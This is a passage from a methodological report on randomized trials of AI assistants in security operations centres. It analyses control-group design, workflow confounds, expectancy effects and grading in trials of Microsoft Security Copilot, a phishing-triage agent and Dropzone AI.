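Suppose the true saving is 10 minutes and the trial omits the owner lookup for both groups. If the assistant can find owners by itself, $c = 2$ and $t = 0$, and the measured saving rises to 12 minutes. But if the assistant produces half-finished reports without the lookup, $t$ might be 5, and the measured saving falls to 7 minutes. The university's assistant had similar trouble on 12 of the 108 tickets, where its tools returned nothing useful and analysts filled in details about the device, user or suspicious data by hand.

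A team that can't copy its own records can get some realistic data from public sources. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) released GUIDE, a collection of one million real incidents with 13 million pieces of evidence, which customers' analysts had labelled. The team would still have to turn these records into searchable logs and add enough ordinary activity that the attack doesn't stand out. The model under test may also have been trained on public data. Microsoft has published a test environment, CTI-REALM, in which AI agents explore security records and write detection rules. It may suit a trial with the engineers who write those rules better than one with analysts who sort alerts.

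A SOC may have no record of how fast its analysts normally work, which makes it hard to check that they are working at normal speed. In the university SOC, no system logged when an analyst began a ticket by hand, so the researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates. One analyst estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. With the assistant, that analyst's median time was 20.6 minutes, which is more than twice the estimate for a routine ticket and about equal to or less than the estimate for a complex one. The researchers put the time saved by the three heaviest users at 30–50%, but this figure relies on the same kind of estimate, and the measured times include interruptions.

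A trial team could time a few dozen tickets on real shifts, then ask analysts who won't take part in the trial to work similar tickets in a replica of their usual setup. If tickets take 12 minutes on shift and 18 in the replica, something is missing or awkward, and the team should find out what before it recruits anyone. Access to a tool doesn't guarantee good use of it. SANS reports that in the 2026 survey, SOCs with skilled staff gave their technology an average grade of 2.76, against 2.14 in SOCs with less capable staff, although skilled teams may also buy better tools.

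Publishing the list of tools can conflict with security. The university researchers withheld their assistant's code because its settings would reveal which data the SOC checks and where its coverage ends. A trial team can publish the products, their versions and the share of cases in which each was used, without naming the SOC or printing its detection rules, and let an outside reviewer inspect the rest in confidence.

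### Microsoft's Security Copilot trials

The best-documented trials of security operations centre (SOC) work tested Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, from October 2023 to January 2024. In Edelman, Bono and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, participants from outside Microsoft logged into a security console set up for the experiment, where they summarised an incident, analysed scripts, answered questions about an incident report and chose response steps.

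Both groups used the same console, Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines alerts from devices, email, accounts and cloud applications. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* explains that participants were randomly assigned to use the console with or without Copilot. The console contained two staged incidents, a ransomware attack and a fraud that used a compromised mailbox. Everyone received an introduction to Defender before starting. One trial recruited 149 novices and the other 147 professionals, 110 of whom had at least five years' experience.

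Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, a white paper on both trials, give these results for the multiple-choice questions and for speed:

| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score without Copilot (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Score with Copilot (out of 15) | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Gain in accuracy | 35% | 7% |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 25.9% | 23.1% |

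To compare times "at equal accuracy", the researchers estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, then compared that estimate with the Copilot group's actual time. Edelman (2024) reports the novices' gain as 44% instead of 35% in *Selected Copilot Experiments*. According to the white paper, its figures changed from a November 2023 draft after the team revised its data cleaning, which may explain the discrepancy.

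These results are dated because the assistant was an early version that often took more than 20 seconds to open. Security Copilot also now comes with Microsoft 365 E5, a business subscription, according to Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*. A console without Copilot would therefore no longer represent the usual tools of E5 customers.

The control condition didn't fully represent the professionals' usual tools in 2023 either. Edelman and colleagues write that security professionals routinely use dozens of tools, but that in the experiment "we gave them none of their standard tools." They use this to explain why professionals liked Copilot slightly less than novices did, but don't discuss how it affects the speed and accuracy estimates. Some participants may have known Defender from their jobs, since they worked for Microsoft and other large companies through a staffing agency,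 but the rest worked without their usual tools.

The lack of their usual tools probably inflated professionals' gain from Copilot on these tasks, most clearly in script analysis. A professional can normally run a suspicious script through a decoding utility or in a sandbox, and Copilot's explanation of the script partly replaces both. Script analysis was also the only one of the three multiple-choice sections in which professionals with Copilot scored significantly higher, by 12%. Nobody measured how much the usual tools would have added to either group's score. To illustrate with invented numbers, if they had added 0.4 points to the control group's overall score and 0.1 to the Copilot group's, the 7% gain in accuracy would have shrunk to about 4% (9.84 with Copilot against 9.47 without).

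The trial could also be biased in the opposite direction, because Copilot can write log queries and retrieve threat intelligence, and a SOC with more data to search might get more from those features than the participants could. But the trial's tasks mostly involved explaining and summarising what was already in the console, so this probably matters less.

A later Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), avoided the problem by using live SOCs, each with its own tools. It compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't. There was no significant difference in the first two months after adoption. In the third month, the adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group, which was barely significant at the 5% level (P = 0.0487).

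The study doesn't show that the laboratory's 23% was too low. The organisations chose for themselves whether to adopt, and as Bono and colleagues point out, those that expected to benefit most were probably the most likely to pay. Some may also have hired analysts or bought other software at the same time. The study had realistic tools but no random assignment, so it can't show how much the missing tools biased the earlier trials.

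### How baseline skill changes the gain

Novices gained 2.52 points from Copilot and professionals gained 0.67. Almost all of that 1.85-point difference comes from the control groups, where professionals outscored novices by 1.92 points. The two groups scored within 0.07 points of each other when they had Copilot. Professionals in the control group already know part of what Copilot would have supplied, so their training and experience shrink the measured gain, just as giving the control group better tools does.

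A buyer therefore needs the result for its own mix of staff. If a SOC has three new hires and seven experienced analysts, and the trial figures apply to them, the average gain is 0.3 × 2.52 + 0.7 × 0.67 = 1.2 points, with more than 60% of it coming from the new hires. A SOC that used the novice trial to predict the benefit for its senior staff would expect nearly four times the gain measured in the professional trial.

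Skill may not explain the whole gap, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be novices or professionals, and the two trials ran at different times and recruited differently. On the questions about response steps, novices with Copilot scored 3.87 out of 5 and professionals with Copilot scored 2.97, which doesn't fit the idea that Copilot simply brings everyone up to the same standard. The professionals may have trusted their own judgement over Copilot's advice, or the questions may have suited that advice better than they suited normal practice.

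The time savings, by contrast, were nearly the same (25.9% and 23.1%). This may be because professionals without their usual tools keep their knowledge but lose much of their speed. They still recognise an attack in an unfamiliar console, but they have no saved queries and have to hunt for the right menu. If so, their time saving would shrink more than their accuracy gain in a trial that let them use their usual tools. Nobody has run that trial, so this is only a guess.

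### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

The trial that compared Dropzone AI's assistant with GuardDuty and Sentinel raises the same question about missing tools. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, ran it in July and August 2025. Dropzone AI, a corporate member of CSA, supported the trial but, according to CSA, had no influence on the research. The 148 participants investigated two alerts that had already passed initial sorting. One concerned access to a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud, and the other a series of failed logins to Microsoft Entra, an account management service.

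Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts with the assistant were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. The accuracy figures need some care. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the share of participants who correctly decided whether the alert needed further action:

| Alert | With Dropzone | Control | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
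| Storage bucket | 97% | 68% | 29 points | 43% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 22 points | 35% |

CSA's headline "22–29%" is in percentage points, whereas Microsoft's 7% is a relative gain, equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points (0.67 out of 15). Virtualization Review printed 86% and 81% for the control group, which would make the differences only 11 and 4 points. CSA's own figures match its headline and are more likely to be right.

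Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC* names only two tools for the control group: GuardDuty, which raises alerts about suspicious activity in Amazon's cloud, and Sentinel, a SIEM platform. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes the control group as working "without automated assistance", which, taken literally, also rules out playbooks.

For these two alerts, the missing context could matter more than a missing console. Whether an open storage bucket is a problem depends on whether its owner meant it to be public, and an analyst would normally check the asset records or ask. With failed logins, it helps to know whether the account's owner is travelling or has just changed a password. If control participants had no way to find out, some of their wrong answers were the result of missing information. A reviewer would want to ask the researchers:

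- Could the Dropzone group also open GuardDuty and Sentinel, or did the assistant replace them?
- Did the assistant have access to any data that the control group couldn't search?
- Which participants used GuardDuty and Sentinel in their own jobs?
- Could control participants look up owners, consult procedures or ask a colleague?

Whether analysts already knew the tools also affects how to interpret another of the trial's findings. CSA scored each investigation on seven criteria and found that completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the control group, compared with 16% in the Dropzone group. CSA attributes the drop to fatigue, but two alerts are not much work, and control participants presumably had to switch from GuardDuty to a different console for the second. Analysts who knew Amazon's tools better than Microsoft's could have done worse on the second alert without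 being tired.

### The case for a stripped control

Researchers still have good reasons to take away the control group's usual tools. One is to isolate the assistant's effect. If 147 professionals each brought their own tools, the control condition would differ for every participant, and some of the tools might contain AI. With a single console, everyone in the control group works under the same conditions.

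But random assignment spreads good and bad tools across both groups, so the variety makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If it raised the standard deviation of investigation times from 8 minutes to 10, the trial would need (10/8)² = 1.56 times as many participants for the same precision. Recruiting them would be expensive, but it would restore the lost precision, whereas a larger sample can't make up for a missing tool. Giving everyone the same set of usual tools would also remove much of the variety.

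Cost is a better argument, because a replica needs licences, realistic records and someone to maintain it, and an experiment in a working SOC may be impossible. The university researchers had spent months earning the analysts' trust and still judged controlled experiments infeasible there. Edelman calls field experiments the gold standard, but lists privacy and the difficulty of measuring speed among the reasons for working in a laboratory. But a tool audit can reduce the cost of a replica. In the invented SOC above, analysts would lose 20.7 minutes if they had none of the listed resources. Log search, the EDR console, the owner lookup and a senior colleague account for 19.6 of those minutes, so reproducing those four would provide most of the benefit.

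The remaining objection to familiar tools is that if control participants use tools they have known for years and the treatment group gets a product it has never seen, the assistant may look bad simply because it is new. Putting both groups in an unfamiliar console would make them equally inexperienced. The objection is strong when the assistant replaces the usual tools, but much weaker when the treatment group keeps those tools and has the assistant as well, because then only the assistant is new, and participants can practice with it before the trial. An unfamiliar console also biases the result, since an assistant that explains the console will seem more useful than it would to people who know the console well.

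A control group without the usual security tools is still sensible for an early test of whether a feature helps at all, as long as nobody uses the result to predict savings in a well-equipped SOC. Microsoft's control group did have the usual tools for a small company whose only security product is Defender.

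## Separating the assistant's help from workflow changes and expectations

Two groups of analysts can have the same log platform, records and colleagues and still differ in more than whether they have the assistant. A commercial assistant usually comes with a screen that gathers the evidence in one place. It may also move the most suspicious alerts to the top of the queue, or close some alerts before an analyst sees them. Analysts who have the assistant also know they have it, and often expect to do well. A trial with only two groups measures the combined effect of the assistant's help, these workflow changes and the analysts' expectations.

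That may be the right figure for a SOC that will buy the whole package, but it is wrong for a SOC that could sort its queue with a filter it already owns, or for a laboratory that wants to know what its model contributes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the two conditions identical except for AI access. In one of its examples of a bad comparison, the treatment group gets AI and a structured workflow, while the control group gets neither. Such a trial doesn't show how well the control group would have done with the workflow alone.

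### Taking the package apart with extra groups

The simplest remedy is to add a third group that gets everything in the package except the part being tested. Suppose a product sorts the alert queue and shows a verdict on each alert. If one group gets the ordinary queue, one gets the sorted queue, and one gets the sorted queue with verdicts, the trial can measure the effects of the sorting and the verdicts separately.

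A two-by-two design adds the remaining combination, verdicts in an unsorted queue. Here are invented results, in alerts correctly handled per hour:

| | No verdicts | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted queue | 10 | 14 |
| Sorted queue | 16 | 18 |

The whole package adds 8 alerts per hour. The verdicts account for 2 of those (25%) if they are added after sorting, but 4 (50%) if they are added before it. The two features overlap because analysts who can see verdicts can do some of the sorting themselves. A three-group trial would produce only one of these percentages, and readers could easily mistake it for a fixed property of the product. For a SOC that already sorts its queue, the relevant gain is the one from adding verdicts, from 16 to 18 alerts per hour.

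Adding groups makes each group smaller, but a two-by-two design still uses every participant to test each feature. With 160 analysts, 40 in each cell, researchers can compare all 80 who had verdicts with all 80 who didn't. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of the other is much harder. The guidelines estimate that testing this kind of interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a main effect.

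Researchers with few analysts can also have each person work under every condition. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts on a dashboard that explained its alerts in four styles. Each person handled 16 alerts, four per style, and the researchers rotated the order so that practice would not favour one style. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in skill between groups. The design works less well when people carry what they learn in one condition into the next. For example, an analyst who has seen a good explanation of one suspicious login may look for the same clues later, when the explanation is gone.

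### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

Large companies can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week from employees who suspect that an email is phishing, and most of the emails are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it for Microsoft on 167 external security analysts, whom he randomly assigned to three groups:

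- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent suspected first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and Bono told the group roughly how accurate the verdicts were.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of sorted order, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

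Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had classified 82 of the 93 as benign and 11 as malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so to give the analysts mistakes to catch, Bono reversed some of its verdicts and substituted plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email marked as benign and one benign email marked as malicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified malicious email earned four times as many points as a benign one.

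In Bono's headline result, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of analyst time as the control group, but this figure is calculated for a workflow that nobody in the trial used. The product closes emails it judges benign and leaves the rest to people, whereas the Aware analysts went through all 25 emails. Bono therefore combined the analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the others, and counted only the time analysts spent on flagged emails.

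The calculation compares two rates of true positives (malicious emails correctly identified) per minute:

$$\text{control} = \frac{p \times r}{T_c} \qquad\qquad \text{with agent} = \frac{\pi \times a}{T_a}$$

For the control group, $p$ is the share of reported emails that are malicious, $r$ is the share of those malicious emails that analysts catch, and $T_c$ is the average time per email. With the agent, $\pi$ is the agent's precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious), $a$ is the share of those malicious emails that analysts confirm, and $T_a$ is the average time per flagged email.

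Most of the gain comes from replacing $p$ with the agent's precision, $\pi$. In the original 93 emails, $p$ is 11/93, or 11.8%, and $\pi$ is 100%. If analysts spent the same time on every email and caught the same share of attacks, this change alone would make them 8.5 times as productive. The reported ratio is lower because analysts spent longer on each flagged email than the control group spent on an average email.

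Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group's answers and attributed 83% of the gain to shortening the queue by removing emails judged benign, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. These percentages imply that the shorter queue alone made analysts about 5.5 times as productive, and that the verdicts and explanations then raised their output by a further 17–20%.

More than 17% of the gain was due to AI, because the agent also decided which emails to remove. A company with no filter would get both the 17% and the 83%. A company that can already remove many benign emails by other means would gain less, because it already has part of the 83%.

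The ratio also depends on how common attacks are and how accurate the agent is, and Bono recalculated it for other conditions:

| Malicious share of emails | Agent's precision and recall | Ratio to control | Due to shorter queue | Due to verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 | 83% | 17% |

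Recall is the share of malicious emails that the agent flags. According to Bono, 80% is close to what Microsoft measured internally on large random samples, so 5.0 was a better estimate than 6.5 even for a company with Microsoft's mix of emails. The trial preceded the product's general release, and later versions may be more accurate.

### If the control group had an ordinary filter

The control group had to read every email in random order. Some SOCs work that way, but many have rules that close routine reports. Microsoft's documentation for the agent instructs customers to turn off a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about user-reported email, and any rules of their own that do the same. The agent can therefore replace automation that a customer already has, though the documentation doesn't give the accuracy of these rules.

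A rough calculation shows how much an existing filter could matter. Suppose that it removes half of the 82 benign emails and none of the malicious ones. The control group then has 41 + 11 = 52 emails to read instead of 93. If the time per email and the share of attacks caught stay the same, the control group finds the same number of attacks in 52/93 of the time, and the ratio becomes

$$6.53 \times \frac{52}{93} \approx 3.7$$

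The result for the agent doesn't change, because its analysts never read the benign emails in the first place. Stronger filters shrink the ratio further:

| Benign emails removed by the filter | Emails left for the control group | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 52 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 19.2 | 1.3 |

These are illustrations, not estimates for any real SOC. A real filter would also remove some malicious emails. The assumption of constant time is weaker, because analysts may slow down when most of the emails they see are suspicious, which would raise the ratio again. Bono's table of times per email can't show whether they do, because its units are inconsistent. Still, a buyer with a good filter should expect a gain much closer to 2 than to 6.5, and could check by adding a trial group that uses the buyer's existing filter.

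### The attacks that analysts missed

The formula for true positives per minute does not include the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged half of the attacks and closed the rest as benign would score as well as one that flagged them all. To interpret the 6.5 figure, readers therefore need to know how many attacks the agent missed.

Bono's planted errors help with this. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the Aware analysts missed it too, compared with 17% of the control group, who saw no verdict. The verdicts helped when the agent was right to clear an email. Aware analysts correctly passed 86% of these benign emails, compared with 65% for the control group. Analysts who saw the verdicts were therefore more likely than the control group to call an email benign when the agent did, whether or not it was right.

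Analysts didn't defer in the same way to the agent's "malicious" verdicts. When the agent wrongly flagged a benign email, 54% of the Aware group and 48% of the control group called it malicious, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.568). Bono takes this as evidence that analysts weren't automatically accepting the agent's warnings.

He also argues that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, since they tend to accept a benign verdict. The trial's figures support this argument less than he suggests. Suppose that an agent with 80% recall receives 100 malicious emails and wrongly clears 20. At the rates in the trial, analysts would catch about 17 of the 20 without seeing the agent's verdicts and about 11 if they saw them. If the agent closed all 20 without review, nobody would catch any. Catching 11 attacks is not negligible, but whether it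 justifies the hours needed to read all the cleared emails depends on how much damage an attack does.

The same arithmetic explains the result for recall. Analysts confirmed 88% of the attacks that the agent flagged, so an analyst working with an agent that has 80% recall catches 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of attacks. The control group caught 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the difference at −4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.497). But one of his research questions is whether recall stays within a narrow band around that of manual work, such as 3 points either way, and an estimate of −4 doesn't establish this.

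One weakness of the planted errors is that Bono made them from attacks the agent had recognised. An email that really deceives the agent may also be harder for people to catch, in which case both groups would miss more. The order of the emails could also have mattered, because Aware analysts met the wrongly cleared email somewhere after the first five, among 19 benign ones, and may have been less alert by then. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help to separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table gives the rates only for the Aware and control groups.

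### Matching the screens

In Bono's trial, the Aware group's task page differed from the control group's by a single line, which gave the agent's verdict. The explanation was a text file in the folder where everyone found the email's screenshots, links and attachments. An Aware analyst therefore could not have gained from a better layout or quicker access to the evidence. Microsoft's earlier Copilot trials also kept the screens similar by giving both groups the same Defender console.

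The guidelines recommend this kind of matching, with a placeholder interface for the control group that has the same layout but no working AI features. An empty panel marked "AI assistant unavailable" wastes space and reminds control participants that the other group has help they lack. It would be better to leave the panel out or fill it with something neutral, such as the written procedure for that type of alert.

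Giving the control group a copy of the vendor's screen can also slow analysts who are used to their own console, which overstates the gain for a SOC that would otherwise keep that console. Adding a third group that keeps its usual console lets the trial measure both the total gain and the assistant's share of it. Suppose analysts take 30 minutes per alert in their usual console, 27 in the new interface without the assistant and 20 in the new interface with it. The buyer saves 10 minutes per alert, 7 from the assistant and 3 from the interface. That split matters if the buyer could get the interface without the assistant for half the price.

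### Whether belief improves performance

Even with matched screens, the groups will have different expectations. An expectancy effect is a change in performance or self-report that comes from what participants believe about the assistant. Several experiments have tested for this effect by giving people a false description of the technology.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used a factorial design to separate the effect of people's beliefs about a model from the effect of its capability. Each of the 162 participants was assigned one of six language models and read a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. People who had read about a stronger model rated theirs as more intelligent at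 the start (5.46 against 4.79 on a seven-point scale), and the gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of participants' work depended on the model they used, not on the description they read.

Other experiments used technology that did nothing. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In some rounds, the students believed AI was correcting their movements. They expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, accuracy, perceived workload and usability ratings didn't differ. The sample was large enough to detect only a medium-sized effect, so a small one remains possible. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who solved word puzzles with a sham AI rated their own performance higher, but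 their error rate didn't change significantly.

The contrary evidence comes from Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen, once with a sham AI supposedly adjusting the pace and once without. The 64 people analysed performed somewhat better on average with the sham AI, and a statistical model of their decisions suggested that they took in information faster. Half of the participants had read beforehand that the system was unreliable and made performance worse, but they still expected it to help. An online follow-up with 95 people found the same optimism.

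These experiments suggest that people's beliefs about an AI tool reliably change what they say about it but have little or no effect on how well they perform. None of the experiments involved security analysts, and the tasks were short, so the results apply only loosely to security work. Morabito and colleagues also found a change in behaviour that could matter more in a SOC. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a stronger model submitted text that was closer to the model's own wording. An analyst who overrates an assistant might likewise accept more of its verdicts. More of the assistant's mistakes could then get through, even if average accuracy stayed the same because the assistant was usually right.

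Bono's trial can't separate the effect of believing that help came from an AI from the effect of the information itself. The Aware group received verdicts and explanations and knew they came from an AI, whereas the Blind group had none of these. The 17% therefore includes any effect of expectations. A fourth group could have received the same verdicts and explanations under the label "automatic filter". Any difference between that group and the Aware group would come from the label.

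If control participants know that others have AI, some may get discouraged and stop trying, which inflates the measured gain. Others may work harder to prove that they don't need it, which shrinks the gain. Researchers can reduce both effects by describing the trial as a study of alert investigation and by promising the control group access to the assistant afterwards. If bonuses depend on rank, researchers should rank participants within their own group, so that the control group isn't competing for money against people with AI.

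### Who can be blinded

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which group a participant belongs to. In drug trials a placebo pill can blind the patients. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that this is often infeasible with AI, because participants talk to the system openly and it is central to how they do the task. Blinding other people is easier:

| Role | Can they be blinded? | How |
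|---|---|---|
| Participants | Rarely, if only one group has an assistant | Give both groups an assistant with the same screen and a neutral name |
| Staff who run the sessions | Partly | Use a fixed script, and have someone else set up the accounts |
| Graders | Usually | Remove names and formatting, shuffle the work, and use people with no other role in the trial |
| Statisticians | Yes | Label the groups A and B until the analysis is final |

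Researchers can blind participants when the assistant works in the background, as it did for Bono's Blind group. They can also blind participants when the trial compares an old and a new version of an assistant, which is often the right comparison for a release decision. Some participants will still guess which version they have from the quality of the answers.

Graders may also guess which group a report came from, since reports written with AI often have a recognisable style. A trial team can check this by asking them to guess for each report. If the groups are the same size, graders who are right about half the time are effectively blind. If they are right 90% of the time, it helps to have an assistant extract the findings from each report into a plain list before grading, or to ask participants for answers that can be graded without judgement. Bono's analysts only had to choose between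 "malicious" and "not malicious", so grading left no room for bias once the experts had agreed on the right answers.

### What Copilot users believed, and what the grader checked

Microsoft's Copilot trials show how much self-reports can differ from measured performance. Edelman and colleagues asked the novices with Copilot how much time it had saved them. The average answer was 38 minutes, but the control group finished only 5 minutes later than the Copilot group.

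The two figures aren't quite comparable. Many control participants seem to have given up and guessed or left questions blank, so the control group looked faster than it would have with full effort. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been estimating how long the same quality of work would have taken them without Copilot. They still conclude that the novices overestimated the time saved by a factor of about seven. A SOC that ran a pilot without a control group and then surveyed its staff would have only the 38-minute estimate.

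Automated grading caused a different problem. Participants also wrote a summary of the incident, and those with Copilot could paste in the summary it generated. A language model then checked each summary against a list of 15 key facts:

| | With Copilot | Control | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10.6 facts | 5.9 facts | 80% |
| Professionals | 6.95 facts | 4.67 facts | 49% |

The researchers didn't instruct the grader to look for unsupported claims. A summary with ten correct facts and three invented ones would have scored the same as one with only the ten correct facts. In an incident report, an invented detail can send the response team to the wrong machine, so invented details should lower the score.

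Nobody knows whether the Copilot summaries contained more unsupported claims than the control group's, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown. If, for example, the professionals' Copilot summaries contained one more unsupported claim on average than the control group's, and each such claim cancelled one correct fact, the professionals' gain would fall from 2.28 facts to 1.28, or from 49% to 27%. A better scheme would be for blinded security experts to check a random sample of summaries for both omissions and unsupported claims, and compare their scores with the automated ones.

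The automated grader also gave the Copilot group higher marks for writing, by 19% for novices and 10% for professionals. It may give higher marks to prose that resembles its own, even when the group labels are hidden. Comparing its marks with those of human graders, separately for each group, would reveal any such bias.

### When expectations belong in the estimate

Paskov and colleagues write that researchers have to choose whether to treat behaviour driven by expectations as a confound or as part of realistic AI use. The decision that the trial informs usually determines which to choose.

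Consider an invented trial that crosses two models with two descriptions, in the manner of Morabito and colleagues. The figures are the share of alerts that analysts classify correctly:

| | Described as the new model | Described as the old model |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 78% |
| Old model | 72% | 70% |

An ordinary trial, in which participants know which model they have, would compare 80% with 70% and show a gain of 10 points, 8 from the model and 2 from the description. A laboratory reporting what its new model adds should use the 8-point figure. A SOC considering an upgrade will tell its analysts which model they have, so 10 points is the better forecast of its gain, provided the enthusiasm lasts.

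The 2-point gain may not last. According to the guidelines, people can perform better at first because a tool is new, and a short trial ends before this effect wears off. If the 2 points disappear after a month, a SOC with a three-year contract will get a gain of only 8 points for nearly all of the contract. Researchers can check for this drop by comparing the first and last weeks of a longer trial.

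Participants should also be told the same things about the assistant that analysts would be told on the job. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and these rates exactly matched the emails in their queues. This stood in for the experience that regular users gain over months. SOC analysts who have seen only the vendor's advertising might misplace their trust more often, and miss more attacks, than the trial found.

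A cautious script won't necessarily lower expectations, as Kloft and colleagues found with their discouraging description, so measuring expectations is safer. Before the first task, researchers can ask every participant to estimate how many alerts they will get right and how long they will take, then check whether the optimists in each group did better. This check can't prove that belief caused any difference, because optimists may also be more skilled. But it adds only two questions, whereas a full factorial trial with false descriptions needs more participants, ethics board approval and a debriefing.

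## Deciding how much AI the control group may use

Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance compared analysts who had an AI assistant with analysts who had none. Many security operations centers no longer choose between AI and no AI, because their analysts already ask a chatbot about an odd command or let the log platform write their queries. A trial designer has to decide whether the control group keeps this help. If not, the designer also has to stop participants from using tools they can easily open in a browser.

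### How much AI defenders already use

In a ten-month trial at eSentire, 31% of analysts' questions to GPT-4 were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, and only some of the analysts became regular users. CSIRO (2025) found that analysts asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in just 4% of requests. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a better guide to the kinds of help analysts look for than to how much they use AI today.

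More recently, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Nineteen used commercial cloud models, such as ChatGPT, in their SOCs. Almost all found language models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, and many valued them for turning a plain request into a log query. Some of this AI is built into security products. One security chief said the organisation's log platform writes the queries, so no technical knowledge is needed.

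Most of the practitioners wanted AI to assist with decisions rather than make them, and they generally rated incident analysis as not yet feasible. A few SOCs had gone further, including one at a company with more than 150,000 employees, where an LLM handled part of the work on "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Thurner and colleagues advertised a study about language models and turned away three volunteers who had never used one. They also warn that participants may have kept quiet about unauthorised use. One security chief told them that employees forward work data to their private email to paste it into ChatGPT. A company's ban on chatbots therefore doesn't prove that its analysts don't use them, so a trial designer should survey the analysts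 anonymously.

Surveys cover more organisations but define AI loosely. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 qualified responses, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. These tools can include older software that flags unusual activity, so the 79% doesn't measure how many SOCs have a chatbot. It also isn't comparable with SANS's 2025 figure of 42%, which counted SOCs that used such tools "out of the box" with no customisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, network defenders in another 2026 SANS survey reported using AI most effectively for detecting unusual behaviour (48%) and training staff in security awareness (45%), which are different tasks from investigating an alert.

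AI use can also change quickly within one SOC. At the university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts used the new AI assistant on almost no tickets in its first four weeks. Use grew after the researchers added screenshots that let analysts check its evidence at a glance, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of tickets. One analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A tool audit in April would have recorded that the SOC didn't use AI, which would have been wrong by August. Designers should repeat the AI part of the audit just before the trial begins.

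### Four rules for the control group

The designer can forbid all AI, allow the AI features in products the organisation already has, allow any public model, or give the control group the previous version of the assistant. The example of analysts who take 20 minutes per alert with the tested assistant can show how much the choice matters. They take 30 minutes with only their usual tools and 24 when they also have a public chatbot. Suppose they take 27 minutes with the AI features in their existing products and 22 with the assistant's previous version.

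| AI the control group may use | Question the trial answers | Control's minutes per alert | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | What does the assistant add to work without AI? | 30 | 33% |
| Features in existing products | What does it add to AI the organisation already has? | 27 | 26% |
| Any public model | What does it add to AI that anyone can get? | 24 | 17% |
| Previous version of the assistant | What does the upgrade add? | 22 | 9% |

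A control group without AI gives the largest saving, twice what a SOC whose analysts already use a public chatbot would get. For such a SOC, the comparison is already out of date when the trial starts. But the baseline stays stable over time, because work without AI doesn't improve with every new model. The protocol should say "no generative AI" or list the forbidden products. SOCs used machine learning to detect anomalies long before chatbots, so a ban on all AI could remove part of their detection software.

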